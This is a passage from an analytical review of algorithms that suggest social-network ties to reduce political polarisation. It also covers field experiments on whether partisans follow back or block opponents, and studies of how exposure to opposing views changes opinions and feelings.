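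The opinion-aware methods also have the drawback of giving many of the new ties to people with extreme opinions, because the widest gaps in opinion are between those people. Rácz and Rigobon observed them become more central in some of the networks. On a real platform, this would give the most extreme accounts a larger audience.

The reductions were smallest on the random network, where even the best method cut P by 41%. This network has no bottleneck to bridge, and its members have about 20 ties each. Innate polarisation is about 83 and expressed polarisation only 0.24, so social influence already removes nearly all of the polarisation.

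Rácz and Rigobon also describe the gains on the hub-dominated network as limited. They argue that hubs hardly react to one more tie, because they already average over so many neighbours, and that they keep pulling those neighbours towards their own opinions. This explanation fits the results for random ties and the Fiedler method, which cut P by 21% and 28%, better than those for the opinion-aware methods, which cut P by 64%. The opinion-aware methods cut P by only 50% on the network with two communities, although 500 new ties were a smaller addition there (4% against 10%). Hubs seem to be more of an obstacle to a planner who doesn't know people's opinions.

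The benefit of adding more ties diminishes quickly. On Twitter, the first 50 ties from the two best methods roughly halved P, and the next 50 reduced it by about half as much. On Reddit, most of the reduction came from the first few ties. A platform could therefore get much of the predicted benefit from a small number of suggestions, if it chose them well and people accepted them.

### Designing a network from scratch

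Musco and colleagues considered a far more powerful planner, who can discard the existing network and redistribute the same total tie weight. They minimised the polarisation–disagreement index, P + D, which is convex, so an algorithm can find the best possible network. They report that the index fell from 138.02 to 0.0022 for the Reddit data and from 199.84 to 30.1 for the Twitter data.

The optimal Reddit network spreads its weight over 103,050 ties, about two thirds of all possible pairs. Musco and colleagues thinned it to 7,521 ties, fewer than the original 8,969, with almost no loss. They prove that such a thinned network always exists, and that the number of ties it needs for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of people. The optimal networks looked closer to random than to the split they had suspected, between people above and below the average opinion.

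The 60,000-fold figure is probably far too high. The index can't exceed the polarisation of innate opinions, which is at most a quarter of the number of people if opinions run from 0 to 1, as Musco and colleagues assume. For the 548 Twitter users, that limit is 137, well below the reported starting value of 199.84.

The Reddit figure has a similar problem. Rácz and Rigobon give a P of 0.0053 for what appears to be the same network. When ties have weight 1, D is at most P times the number of people, so the index could have started at no more than about 3. A fall from 3 to 0.0022 would be about 1,400-fold. The discrepancy may arise because the starting values include the average opinion, which the definition of P subtracts.

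No platform could carry out this design, whatever the true size of the improvement. It would replace almost all the ties that people chose for themselves, and Rácz and Rigobon note that users may be upset. The design is also optimal for one set of opinions on one topic, so a new controversy would require a new network. The algorithm must also set a weight for every pair of people. This took a couple of hours on a laptop for about 150,000 pairs, and a platform with a million users has 500 billion pairs.

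### Large networks

Zhu, Bao and Zhang (2021), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation*, returned to the more realistic task of adding k ties to an existing network, this time to reduce the index. Adding ties never raises the index, but they show that it lacks submodularity, the property that each tie helps less the more ties there already are. The standard theorem guaranteeing that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction therefore doesn't apply.

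A small example shows how the property fails. Suppose three people have innate opinions of 0, 0 and 1 and no ties. Adding a tie between persons 1 and 2 leaves the index unchanged, because they already agree. But if person 2 already has a tie to person 3, adding the same tie lowers the index from 0.333 to 0.292, because person 3 can now influence person 1 through person 2. Greedy selection can therefore undervalue ties that are useful only in combination, but Zhu and colleagues prove that its result is within a constant factor of the best possible.

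The running time of their basic algorithm grows with the cube of the number of people, so a network ten times as large takes a thousand times as long. They therefore add a faster approximate version, whose running time is roughly proportional to the number of existing ties multiplied by k.

*Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* speeds this up further by replacing most of the algebra with random walks. Each walk starts at one person. At every person it visits, including the first, it stops with probability 1/(1 + d), where d is that person's number of ties, and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. The starting person's expressed opinion is the average innate opinion of the people where such walks stop. The algorithm can therefore estimate the effect of a tie from short walks around its two ends, without solving equations for the entire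 network. It saves more time by having walks that meet share the rest of their path.

On Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, this method chose 50 ties in about 8 minutes. The fast version from Zhu and colleagues took over 5 hours and lowered the index by almost the same amount. The new method also handled a Twitter network with 41.7 million users and 1.2 billion ties in 42 minutes.

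In these tests, each algorithm chose from only 10,000 candidate ties. Pokec has more than a trillion pairs of users, so someone still has to draw up the shortlist. With opinions between 0 and 1, no single tie can lower the index by more than 1. If opinions are random and evenly spread, the index for Pokec is at least 4,800, so adding 50 ties could lower it by about 1% at most. The algorithms are now fast enough for large platforms, but a noticeable effect would require far more ties.

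Rácz and Rigobon consider the index an inadequate measure of polarisation because disagreement dominates it in dense networks. This is a good reason not to report a fall in the index as a fall in polarisation, but it matters less for choosing ties. Adding weight to a tie lowers the index at a rate equal to the squared gap between the two people's expressed opinions, so disagreement-seeking amounts to coordinate descent on the index. Rácz and Rigobon's experiments therefore compare choosing ties to lower the index with choosing ties to lower P, and the resulting values of P are almost identical. The largest clear difference is on Twitter, where choosing ties for the index leaves P about 10% higher.

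### Random walks in place of opinions

Other researchers try to make it easier to get from one side of a network to the other, without relying on a theory of influence. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* looks for ties that lower the random-walk controversy score. The network is built from retweets and an algorithm splits it into two sides, so the method doesn't require measuring opinions. The paper uses a version of the score from *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* (2015), in which walkers restart after reaching a prominent user. This version ran up to 200 times faster than the original, which matters when the score has to be calculated for thousands of possible ties.

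The algorithm considers only ties between the most retweeted users on opposite sides. The reason comes from a simple case in which each side is a star, with a central user whom everyone else on that side retweets. The researchers prove that, when the stars are very large, the single tie that lowers the score most connects their centres.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives the same ranking for mutual ties. In two stars with ten followers each, where everyone in one has an innate opinion of −1 and everyone in the other +1, P is 22. A tie between the centres lowers it to 16.4, and a tie between two followers lowers it to 18.7. The centres move less than the two followers would, but each centre also shifts the opinions of its ten followers.

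On ten controversial topics, each with 1,610 to 9,434 Twitter users, the method lowered the score more than three general techniques for making networks more cohesive did, and in some cases nearly as much as an exhaustive greedy search. But many of its suggestions were unrealistic. One, for the debate on the US health care law known as Obamacare, was for Mitt Romney to retweet Barack Obama, his opponent in the 2012 presidential election.

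A second version of the algorithm multiplies each tie's effect by an estimate of how likely the user is to accept it, based on how often users with similar leanings had retweeted each other. It suggests less famous pairs with more in common, such as a gun-control organisation and a conservative radio host. If users accepted every suggestion, the score would fall somewhat less than with the first version, but they may accept more of them. Users would still have to endorse the other side's posts rather than just see them.

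*RePBubLik* (Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues, 2021) applies random walks to web pages. Each page supports one of two opinions, and a reader clicks from page to page at random. A page's "bubble radius" is the expected number of clicks before the reader reaches a page with the opposite opinion, up to a limit on how long people browse. With a limit of ten clicks, the radius is 6.5 if one click in ten leads to the other side wherever the reader goes, and 3.8 if one in four does.

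Haddadan and colleagues call a page parochial if its radius is at least half the limit, and they measure a site's structural bias by adding up the radii of its parochial pages. Finding or even approximating the smallest set of links that leaves no parochial pages is computationally hard. Their algorithm instead chooses k links to reduce the bias as much as possible, and under mild conditions its reduction is within a constant factor of the best possible. It places links on pages that readers from many parochial pages are likely to pass through. Each link can lead to any opposing page, since the count that defines the radius stops as soon as the reader reaches one.

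On eight real datasets, the algorithm needed fewer links to reduce the average radius than competing methods did, including one that targets the random-walk controversy score. Adding links between pages is also much easier than suggesting contacts to people, because an editor can add a link without needing consent. But the method only shortens the path to opposing material. It does not model whether readers follow the links or what they think afterwards.

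### Correcting what people think others think

Gehlot, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks*, consider opinions but not influence. People who judge public opinion by their own circle may badly misjudge it. A network's perception gap measures this error by taking the difference between the average opinion in each person's circle, including their own, and the average for the whole network, then squaring these differences and adding them up.

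In the two camps of five, the network's average opinion is 0. Someone without a cross tie hears only their own side's view, which adds 1 to the perception gap. Someone with one cross tie hears five people on their own side, counting themselves, and one opponent. The average of those views is 0.67 away from 0, which adds 0.67², or 0.44. With two cross ties in the network, the gap is 7.8. Adding a third between two people who have none lowers it to 6.7, even if nobody's opinion changes.

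The effect of a new tie is easy to calculate because it changes the perceptions of only the two people it joins, but choosing the best set of ties is computationally hard. If a planner must give k ties to someone who has none, correcting that person's perception completely requires k contacts whose opinions add up to exactly the right total. Picking numbers from a list to reach an exact total is known to be hard. Gehlot and colleagues use this to prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the best one, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

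Greedy selection was close to optimal in tests on networks of 100 people with up to three new ties. Adding 100 ties this way reduced the perception gap by 70% on the Reddit network and 64% on the Twitter network. On larger networks from Facebook, the music site LastFM and the streaming site Twitch, the reductions ranged from 16% to 51%. Gehlot and colleagues also tested ordinary ways of recommending contacts on the Facebook network and a simulated one. Suggesting people with many mutual contacts reduced the gap by less than 5%, as did adding ties at random.

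The method reduces the perception gap less when society is more divided. On a simulated network with two communities, it reduced the gap by 18–20% when opinions were spread out, but by only 9% when everyone was at one extreme or the other. When the two communities held opposite opinions, the reduction shrank from 7% to 2% as they became more separate. Disagreement across ties also rose on every network, by as much as 27% on Twitter, as expected when people meet more of those they disagree with and opinions stay fixed. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, later convergence could offset this increase, but the perception gap is calculated on the assumption that opinions don't converge.

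### What the test data contain

Much of this evidence comes from the same two small networks, one from Twitter and one from Reddit, each with about 550 people. Musco and colleagues, Rácz and Rigobon, and Gehlot and colleagues all use them. Software inferred these people's opinions from the language of their posts. The Twitter users were discussing an election in which three parties won roughly equal shares of the vote, yet each user's opinion is a single number. In the Reddit network, a tie means that two people had posted in at least two of the same forums outside politics, so they may never have communicated with each other.

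The blogs are a clearer case of political division, but each is only labelled conservative or liberal, and a blog isn't a person who averages its neighbours' views. For the Facebook, LastFM and Twitch networks, Gehlot and colleagues drew opinions at random. This tests how an algorithm performs on a network of a given shape, but random opinions don't cluster among friends as real ones tend to.

The outcomes are also simulated, since none of these studies sent a suggestion to a real user. Rácz and Rigobon added 274 ties to a stored Twitter network and calculated with the Friedkin–Johnsen model that polarisation would fall by 88%. They used the same model to guide their choice of ties, so the test can't show whether the model is wrong about people. The test also assumes that everyone accepts the suggested tie and gives it as much weight as any other. The algorithms that do best under this assumption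 choose the pairs who disagree most, who are probably the least likely to accept.

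## Whether people accept suggested ties across groups

Field experiments on Twitter give an idea of how rarely partisans accept strangers from the other side. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues used eight fake accounts to follow 842 real users who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC. The accounts looked like they belonged to ordinary people and had identical descriptions, except for which party they supported and how strongly. The researchers randomly assigned which account followed each user and recorded who followed back. They had planned to include 6,000 users, but after two days Twitter stopped the accounts from following anyone else.

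Users followed back about 15% of the accounts that shared their party and 5% of those that supported the other party, according to MIT News' *How shared partisanship leads to social media connections*. The paper estimates the gap at 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 13.5) and found no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Because assignment was random, shared hobbies or Twitter's own recommendations can't explain the gap.

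If a platform suggested equal numbers of allies and opponents, and users accepted them at these rates, only a quarter of the new ties would cross the divide. To make half of them cross it, the platform would have to suggest three opponents for every ally. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a neutral algorithm would not be enough to foster ties across the divide, and that an algorithm would have to actively counter people's preferences. The result also supports Asikainen and colleagues' assumption that people turn down some candidates from the other group. However, their model applies this assumption to friends of friends, whereas the accounts in the experiment were strangers.

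People may accept a platform's suggestions even less often than they return follows. Someone who receives a follow knows that the other person has shown interest, and may follow back out of politeness.

### Why people prefer their own side

People might follow back political allies because they want agreeable posts in their feed, or because they want to connect with people like themselves. Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, tried to separate these motives in an experiment with 3,013 politically active users in early 2023. The researchers used six accounts, three that looked human and three that were openly bots. Each set had a Democratic, a Republican and a neutral account, and each account retweeted news outlets that matched its politics. Someone who only wants agreeable news should be about as happy to get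 it from a bot as from a person.

For human-looking accounts, the follow-back rate was 17.9 percentage points higher when the account shared the user's party than when it supported the other one. For bots, the gap was only 4.7 points. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that much of the preference is social. A pretest supports this reading, since people expected human-looking accounts and bots to be about equally informative. But users followed back fewer bots overall, which leaves less room for a gap. In relative terms, the difference between the gaps for humans and bots was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

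The neutral accounts make it possible to separate attraction to one's own side from avoidance of the other. The follow-back rate was 8.1 points higher for allies than for neutral accounts and 9.9 points lower for opponents, and the sizes of these two effects don't differ significantly. Close to half of the gap between allies and opponents would therefore remain even if people stopped avoiding opponents.

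Avoidance of opponents may matter more among less political users. In a survey of 990 people with Twitter accounts, respondents imagined that a stranger had followed them. They were 20.5 points less likely to say they would follow back an opponent than a neutral account, but only 6.2 points more likely to say they would follow back an ally, a difference that could be due to chance. Of those who said they would follow back the opponent and gave a usable explanation, 66% mentioned curiosity.

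### Blocking

Users can also block an account, which on Twitter at the time stopped it from following them, contacting them or seeing their posts. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) counted both blocks and follow-backs in two experiments of the same kind. In the first, with 2,010 users just after the 2020 US election, users were about 12 times as likely to block an opponent as an ally. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, which implies that users blocked roughly 6% of opponents and 0.5% of allies.

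The second experiment, in spring 2022, added neutral accounts. The paper gives its size as 2,003 users, but its statistics imply about 4,000 observations. The rates in the table below are calculated from the differences and ratios the paper reports. Users blocked almost 9% of opponents and followed back 4.5%, even though blocking took more effort because they had to open the account's profile and find the option in a menu.

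Democrats blocked opponents more than Republicans did. In the 2020 experiment, Democrats were 26 times as likely to block an opponent as an ally, while Republicans were about 3 times as likely. The accounts' posts probably explain much of this difference. The Republican accounts retweeted less reliable, more slanted and more toxic material, and Martel and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties in a survey where the profiles showed no posts. The most common reason respondents gave for blocking was that they never wanted to see the account's posts (27%). Only 5% said they didn't want the account to see theirs. People therefore seem to block largely to control their own feeds, but this is based on only 96 people who chose to block in these surveys.

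*Rooting for the same team* (Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna, 2023) found a similar pattern in Brazil, with accounts that supported either Lula or Bolsonaro during the 2022 presidential election. Both follow-backs and blocks were more common there.

| Response to a follow | Ally | Neutral account | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-back, Mosleh and colleagues (842 users) | 15% | – | 5% |
| Follow-back, Martel and colleagues (2022) | 17.2% | 11.7% | 4.5% |
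| Block, Martel and colleagues (2022) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Follow-back, Ajzenman and colleagues | 36.8% | – | 16.8% |
| Block, Ajzenman and colleagues | 0.7% | – | 13.0% |

If all 274 ties in Rácz and Rigobon's Twitter simulation linked open opponents, and they accepted at the American rate of 4.5%, the platform would need to make about 6,100 suggestions, or 11 per user. If suggestions led to blocks as often as follows did, there would also be about 540 blocks, or two for every tie formed. That number is probably too high, because people can ignore a suggestion, whereas a new follower can see and reply to what they post. But the simulations leave out blocking, and each block rules out a tie that might have formed later.

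### Reasons to connect other than politics

These experiments involved politically active users and profiles that showed little except politics. Party seems to matter much less among ordinary voters. *Who Follows Whom?* (Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined follows among 1.1 million Twitter accounts matched to US voter records. Living close together was the strongest predictor of a follow. Similarity in age and race also mattered a good deal, while party mattered relatively little. Some of the apparent preference for the same party arose because people follow others who live nearby, and neighbours tend to vote alike.

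A platform might therefore have more success introducing opponents who have something else in common. Ajzenman and colleagues tested this with football. Their accounts could also support a Brazilian club, and the users they followed supported either the same club or a rival. When an account showed no political preference, sharing a club raised the follow-back rate from 22.9% to 36.3%. When the account supported the opposing candidate, sharing a club raised it only from 16.0% to 20.3%. Sharing a club made more difference to blocking. The block rate was 13.5 points higher for political opponents than for allies among supporters of rival clubs, but only 7.9 points higher among supporters of the same club.

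Judging by these figures, people are more likely to accept a tie to someone with opposing politics when the profile doesn't show that person's politics. A platform could suggest contacts based on a shared interest and leave politics out, although users might drop the tie when they learned of the other person's views.

Race also affects acceptance. In an experiment with 5,951 Twitter users, *Racial Minorities Face Discrimination From Across the Political Spectrum* found that users were less likely to follow back Black accounts than White ones, regardless of the users' politics. The human-looking accounts in the 2023 experiment and those in both blocking experiments appeared to belong to White men, so these experiments may overstate how often users would accept ties with people who aren't White men.

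### Multiplying acceptance by effect

If a rejected suggestion has no effect, the expected effect of a suggestion is the probability that the user accepts it times the effect of the tie. By the formula given earlier, adding a tie between i and j lowers the polarisation–disagreement index by (zᵢ − zⱼ)²/(1 + r), where r is smaller for people who are closer in the network.

Suppose a Democrat expresses an opinion of −1 on a scale from −1 to +1, and r is 0.25 for everyone the platform might suggest. The table uses the follow-back rates from Martel and colleagues' 2022 experiment.

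| Suggested contact | Opinion | Fall in index if accepted | Probability of acceptance | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Republican | +1 | 3.20 | 4.5% | 0.144 |
| Moderate who shows no party | +0.4 | 1.57 | 11.7% | 0.183 |
| Centrist who shows no party | 0 | 0.80 | 11.7% | 0.094 |
| Fellow Democrat | −0.8 | 0.03 | 17.2% | 0.006 |

An algorithm that ignored how likely people are to accept a suggested tie would suggest the open Republican. If it took acceptance into account, it would suggest the moderate, who is the better choice by about 27% even though the tie would have only half the effect.

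The centrist is still a worse choice than the open Republican, because the formula squares the difference of opinion but counts the probability of acceptance only once. People followed back neutral accounts 2.6 times as often as opponents, which makes up for a smaller difference of opinion only if that difference is at least 62% of the widest one. Acceptance matters more on a network like Facebook, where both people must agree. If each accepts independently at the rate in the table, the expected falls are 0.006 for the open Republican, 0.021 for the moderate and 0.011 for the centrist, so even the centrist becomes a better choice than the Republican.

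The moderate's advantage depends on not showing a party. In the 842-user experiment, accounts that mildly supported the other party did no better than those that strongly supported it. If users rejected the moderate as often as any other opponent, the expected fall would be only 0.071, half the fall expected for the open Republican. Users may not find moderates attractive as contacts anyway. *Attraction to politically extreme users on social media*, which analysed 3.9 million retweet ties and a survey experiment, found that users tend to prefer people with more extreme politics.

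### Estimating acceptance from existing ties

A platform has to predict whether users will accept a suggested tie, because it can't run a field experiment on every pair. The second version of the algorithm in *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* predicts this from users' positions in the retweet network. It gives each user a score from −1 to +1, based on how quickly a random walk from that user reaches the prominent members of each side, and sorts the scores into ten bands. It then estimates the probability of acceptance for each pair of bands by dividing the number of times users in one band retweeted users in the other by the number of times they had the chance.

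When the researchers tested these estimates on ties that already existed, a real tie scored higher than a missing one 79% of the time, compared with 60% for a standard method based on mutual contacts. Taking acceptance into account lowered the median number of followers of the suggested users from 50,729 to 36,160. It also roughly doubled the overlap between the people who had retweeted each member of a pair, from 2.9% to 6.3%.

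These estimates of acceptance could be too low or too high. They assume that users see every post by the accounts they follow, which makes acceptance look too low because people miss most posts. But they could be too high because they come only from people who had already chosen to follow the account, and people who follow a political opponent are probably more receptive than strangers.

Wang and Kleinberg asked whether the ties people are likely to accept are also the ones that reduce the index most. Platforms usually predict acceptance, or "relevance", from closeness in the network, such as the number of mutual contacts. Other things being equal, the formula also gives a larger reduction for closer pairs, so the two aims are partly compatible. But close contacts usually don't disagree much, which limits the reduction.

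They tested 13 recommendation methods on the small Twitter and Reddit networks described in the previous section. In each trial they hid 100 real ties and mixed them with between 100 and 1,000 pairs of people with no tie. Each method then divided a fixed amount of tie weight among all these pairs, hidden ties included. Only weight on the real ties counted, as if users accepted those and rejected the rest. Each method's score was the resulting fall in the index as a share of the largest fall possible with the same total weight.

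The scores varied widely. One neural network reached 0.95 on Reddit when half of the pairs were real ties, while the Jaccard index, a simple measure of how many contacts two people share, mostly stayed below 0.2. Some methods that were better at finding real ties also reduced the polarisation index more, but others didn't. For most methods, the score fell as the share of false pairs rose, because more of the ties they suggested were false.

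One of the 13 methods minimised the index and ignored relevance. It was the worst at finding real ties, but it reduced the index more than any other method in most settings because the few real ties it chose had large effects. This result gives only limited support for suggesting the most opposed pairs, because the test counts a suggested pair only if the two people had already connected. The test also doesn't penalise bad suggestions, though users who keep receiving them may stop looking at suggestions altogether. Ties in the Reddit network record only shared forums, so they don't show that anyone accepted a connection.

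### Accepting a tie and paying attention to it

Following an account makes someone more likely to see its posts, but doesn't guarantee it. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues report that, on average, about half of the posts Twitter considered for a user's main feed came from accounts the user followed. Twitter then chose which of the posts it had considered to show. Users also rarely like or repost anything from most of the accounts whose posts they receive.

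The follow-back experiments can't show whether people read what their new contacts posted. In the 2023 experiment, Mosleh and colleagues removed each follow-back after recording it, so that the account's follower count wouldn't influence the next user. In Brazil, Ajzenman and colleagues wiped each account after five days. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* counts a retweet as acceptance. A retweet is better evidence of attention, but someone who regularly reads an opponent without retweeting them would count as having rejected the tie.

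A tie that gets little attention also has less effect. Adding a tie of weight w lowers the index by w(zᵢ − zⱼ)²/(1 + wr). If the Democrat in the example accepted the open Republican but gave the tie only a tenth of the usual weight, the index would fall by 0.39 instead of 3.20. With a 4.5% chance of acceptance, the expected fall would be about 0.02, less than 1% of the fall in a simulation with full acceptance and full attention.

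## What contact with the other side does to people's views

Someone who accepts a tie to a political opponent and reads the opponent's posts may still not move towards the opponent's opinions, although the Friedkin–Johnsen model assumes that they will. Researchers have tested this by giving people opposing views to read and then measuring their opinions or feelings. Some participants moved closer to the other side, some moved further away, and many didn't measurably move.

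### Opposing leaders and news outlets

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In late 2017, they offered a random subset of each group $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying beforehand what it would retweet. The bot retweeted 24 tweets a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets. Before and after the month, they answered ten policy questions, which placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

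Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than Republicans who didn't (p = 0.008). Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. Researchers call a shift away from the message a backfire effect. The evidence that Republicans react more strongly than Democrats is weaker than the separate results suggest, because the two shifts differ by only 0.10 points, or about 1.9 standard errors based on the published figures.

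Only 57% of the Republicans accepted the offer. Bail and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.19 points for those who followed the bot all month, 0.31 for those who answered some of the weekly questions correctly, and 0.60 for those who answered all of them correctly. The estimates rise largely because of how they are calculated, so they are weak evidence that closer reading caused a bigger backfire. The method assumes that only the people in question reacted, so it divides the overall effect, 0.12, by their share of the treatment group. Of the 316 Republicans in that group, 121 answered some questions correctly, which gives 0.31. Another 53 answered all of them correctly, which gives about 0.7, not far from the reported 0.60. The 0.31 and 0.60 estimates can't both be right, because each assumes that the other set of people didn't react.

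The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or more tweets by women and ethnic minorities, whom the liberal bot retweeted. The study didn't include a group of Republicans following a conservative bot, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) describes a much larger experiment on Facebook that found no backfire. News from the other side made people slightly less hostile to the opposing party and had no detectable effect on their political opinions. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users and randomly offered them subscriptions to four liberal outlets (such as MSNBC), four conservative ones (such as Fox News) or none. About half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, without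 being paid to. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw, and they could skip the posts or unsubscribe.

About two months later, 17,635 participants took a final survey. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones. For people who subscribed because of the offer, Levy estimates a difference of 0.96 degrees. In national surveys, the gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on the sample, so 0.96 degrees is about a tenth to a quarter of that growth.

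The effect of opposing news may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because the people in the comparison group received more news from their own side, which may have increased their hostility. Levy's comparisons with the control group suggest that the opposing news accounted for most of the difference, but members of the control group were more likely to complete the final survey, which makes those comparisons less reliable.

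People responded to the posts even though the posts had no effect on their opinions. Among the participants who let Levy record their browsing, the two offers changed which news sites people visited. Over the next two weeks, the average slant of those sites differed between the two groups by 14% of the usual difference between conservatives and liberals.

*Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (Saveski, Gillani and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Guess and colleagues that was very similar to Levy's. Participants had an incentive to make Fox News or HuffPost their browser's homepage and to subscribe to the outlet on Facebook. Their feelings towards the parties didn't change significantly, but their trust in mainstream media fell, and the fall was still detectable up to a year later. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Levy's sample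 was roughly ten times the size of those in most related experiments, and a smaller study could easily miss a change of less than one degree.

### Other users' feeds and arguments

Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that replaced a user's Twitter feed with a reconstruction of someone else's. Each time the user pressed a button, the extension picked a feed at random from those of 200 other users, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. The 1,611 participants were volunteers, and 91% leaned left. Many had probably heard of the tool through media coverage. They swapped feeds about three times each on average. They spent 27 seconds, or 29%, longer in an opposing feed than in one from their own side, which implies about two minutes in each opposing feed.

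After scrolling through 50 tweets, users rated several statements from 0 to 100. Those who had seen an opposing feed were 16.4 points more interested in talking to its owner than those who had seen a feed from their own side, but scored 11.2 points lower on understanding why some people might hold the views in the feed (95% interval 1.3 to 21.3). Saveski and colleagues conclude that exposure alone isn't enough to promote understanding. But the two groups were rating their understanding of different views. Users would probably have understood views like their own better even if nobody had swapped feeds, so the lower score doesn't mean that exposure made understanding worse.

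Half of the users saw a prompt before their first swap, which allows a better comparison. The prompt suggested thinking of a disagreement with a friend if they came across something they disagreed with. Among people who then saw an opposing feed, those who had seen the prompt scored 7.9 points higher on understanding than those who hadn't (95% interval 0.4 to 15.3). The interval only just excludes zero, and this was one of many comparisons. Saveski and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's opinions or feelings towards the other party changed.

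Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing opinion polarization*, studied what happens when people read the views of an opponent with whom they have something in common. They first collected 158 short essays on whether the government should redistribute wealth. About six months later, 1,068 other people answered the same questions as the writers about their hobbies, home towns, tastes and views on redistribution. The researchers then randomly assigned each reader a writer who was either similar or dissimilar to them in non-political ways, and who either agreed or disagreed with them about redistribution. Readers saw a profile listing what they shared with the writer, read the essay and answered the redistribution questions again.

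On average, readers moved towards the writer's position, whichever side they had started on. Essays in favour of redistribution had more effect than essays against it, so overall support rose by 0.47 points on a scale from −27 to +27. Readers with strong views became more moderate after an opposing essay and more extreme after one they agreed with. Across all pairs, the gap between the reader's and writer's views shrank slightly.

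Some of this narrowing may be regression to the mean rather than persuasion. People whose first answers happen to be unusually far from the writer's will tend to give nearer answers the second time, whatever they read in between. Every participant read an essay, so there was no control group to measure the size of this effect. Comparing people randomly assigned essays for or against redistribution avoids this problem, and shows that the essays did persuade people.

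Readers also rated how close they felt to the writer, from 1 to 7. Each extra point was associated with 16% higher odds that the gap in opinion narrowed. Balietti and colleagues estimate that the probability of narrowing was 19 percentage points higher for readers who felt very close to the writer than for those who didn't feel close at all. They could assign similarity at random but not closeness, and people who readily feel close to strangers may also be easier to persuade.

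Opposing essays brought opinions together but made readers feel less close to the writer. This drop in closeness was much larger than the rise after an essay that readers agreed with. In Levy's experiment, by contrast, feelings improved while opinions stayed the same. A platform that measured only one of these outcomes could easily misjudge a new tie's effect.

Live conversation with the other side may reduce dislike of it. Starnini and colleagues describe a British experiment by Hobolt and colleagues (2024), in which a representative sample discussed immigration over Zoom. Affective polarisation fell after discussions in politically mixed groups but rose after discussions among like-minded people, whose opinions also became more extreme.

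### Why the results differ

| | Source of opposing views | Exposure | Opinions | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Political leaders and organisations | 24 retweets a day for a month, with payment | Republicans moved away, no clear change for Democrats | Not reported |
| Levy | News outlets | Whatever Facebook showed over two months, without payment | No detectable change | Slightly less hostile to the other party |
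| Saveski and colleagues | Another user's feed | About two minutes per feed | Not measured | More interest in talking to the feed's owner |
| Balietti and colleagues | A stranger's essay | One essay, with payment for taking part | Moved closer | Less close to the writer |

One explanation for the difference is that people react badly to elites. Bail and colleagues note that political leaders are more polarised than ordinary voters, and that dislike of elites may have strengthened the backfire. Balietti and colleagues suggest that a peer's mixture of argument and personal experience seems more genuine and less threatening. A survey experiment by Spitz and colleagues, which Saveski and colleagues summarise, partly fits this explanation. Opposing views from experts increased polarisation on the issue, but those from celebrities had no effect. However, Levy's participants didn't become more extreme,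 even though their opposing views came from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC rather than from peers.

The studies also differed in how much choice people had. Levy's participants knew which outlets they were subscribing to and could ignore them afterwards. Bail's participants agreed to follow an account without knowing its politics, and had a financial reason to keep reading posts they disliked. On an ordinary platform, people would probably scroll past a new contact's posts if they disliked them, so both backfire and persuasion might be less common there.

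Shared identity is the explanation with the most direct support, since Balietti and colleagues deliberately varied how similar partners were and found that similarity increased closeness. Going from low to moderate similarity seemed to matter more than going from moderate to high, partly because a very similar partner may seem artificial. If so, a platform would need to find people who have a few things in common rather than people who are nearly identical.

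The outcomes also differ in how easy they are to change. Balietti's readers answered questions about redistribution shortly after reading an essay on it, whereas Bail and colleagues asked about ten policy issues after a month of tweets on whatever was in the news. The essay experiment was therefore much more likely to detect persuasion, but it can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

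These four experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters. Finding out would take an experiment that used, for example, the same message from a senator and from a neighbour, with and without payment.

### Ignoring distant views or moving away from them

Modellers have two main ways to drop the assumption that every tie pulls people together. In bounded-confidence models, people ignore opinions too far from their own. The Deffuant–Weisbuch model, for example, picks two people at a time. If their opinions differ by no more than a confidence bound c, both move towards each other:

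xᵢ ← xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ) and xⱼ ← xⱼ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ), if |xᵢ − xⱼ| ≤ c.

Otherwise neither opinion changes. The number μ is the share of the gap that each person crosses, and it is at most 1/2. In a related model by Hegselmann and Krause, everyone simultaneously adopts the average of all opinions within their range, including their own.

Neither model anchors people to an innate opinion, so disagreement lasts because groups stop listening to each other. If opinions in a very large population start evenly spread between 0 and 1, the Deffuant–Weisbuch model ends in consensus whenever c is above 1/2. With a small enough c, the population splits into clusters that no longer influence each other, even if ties connect them.

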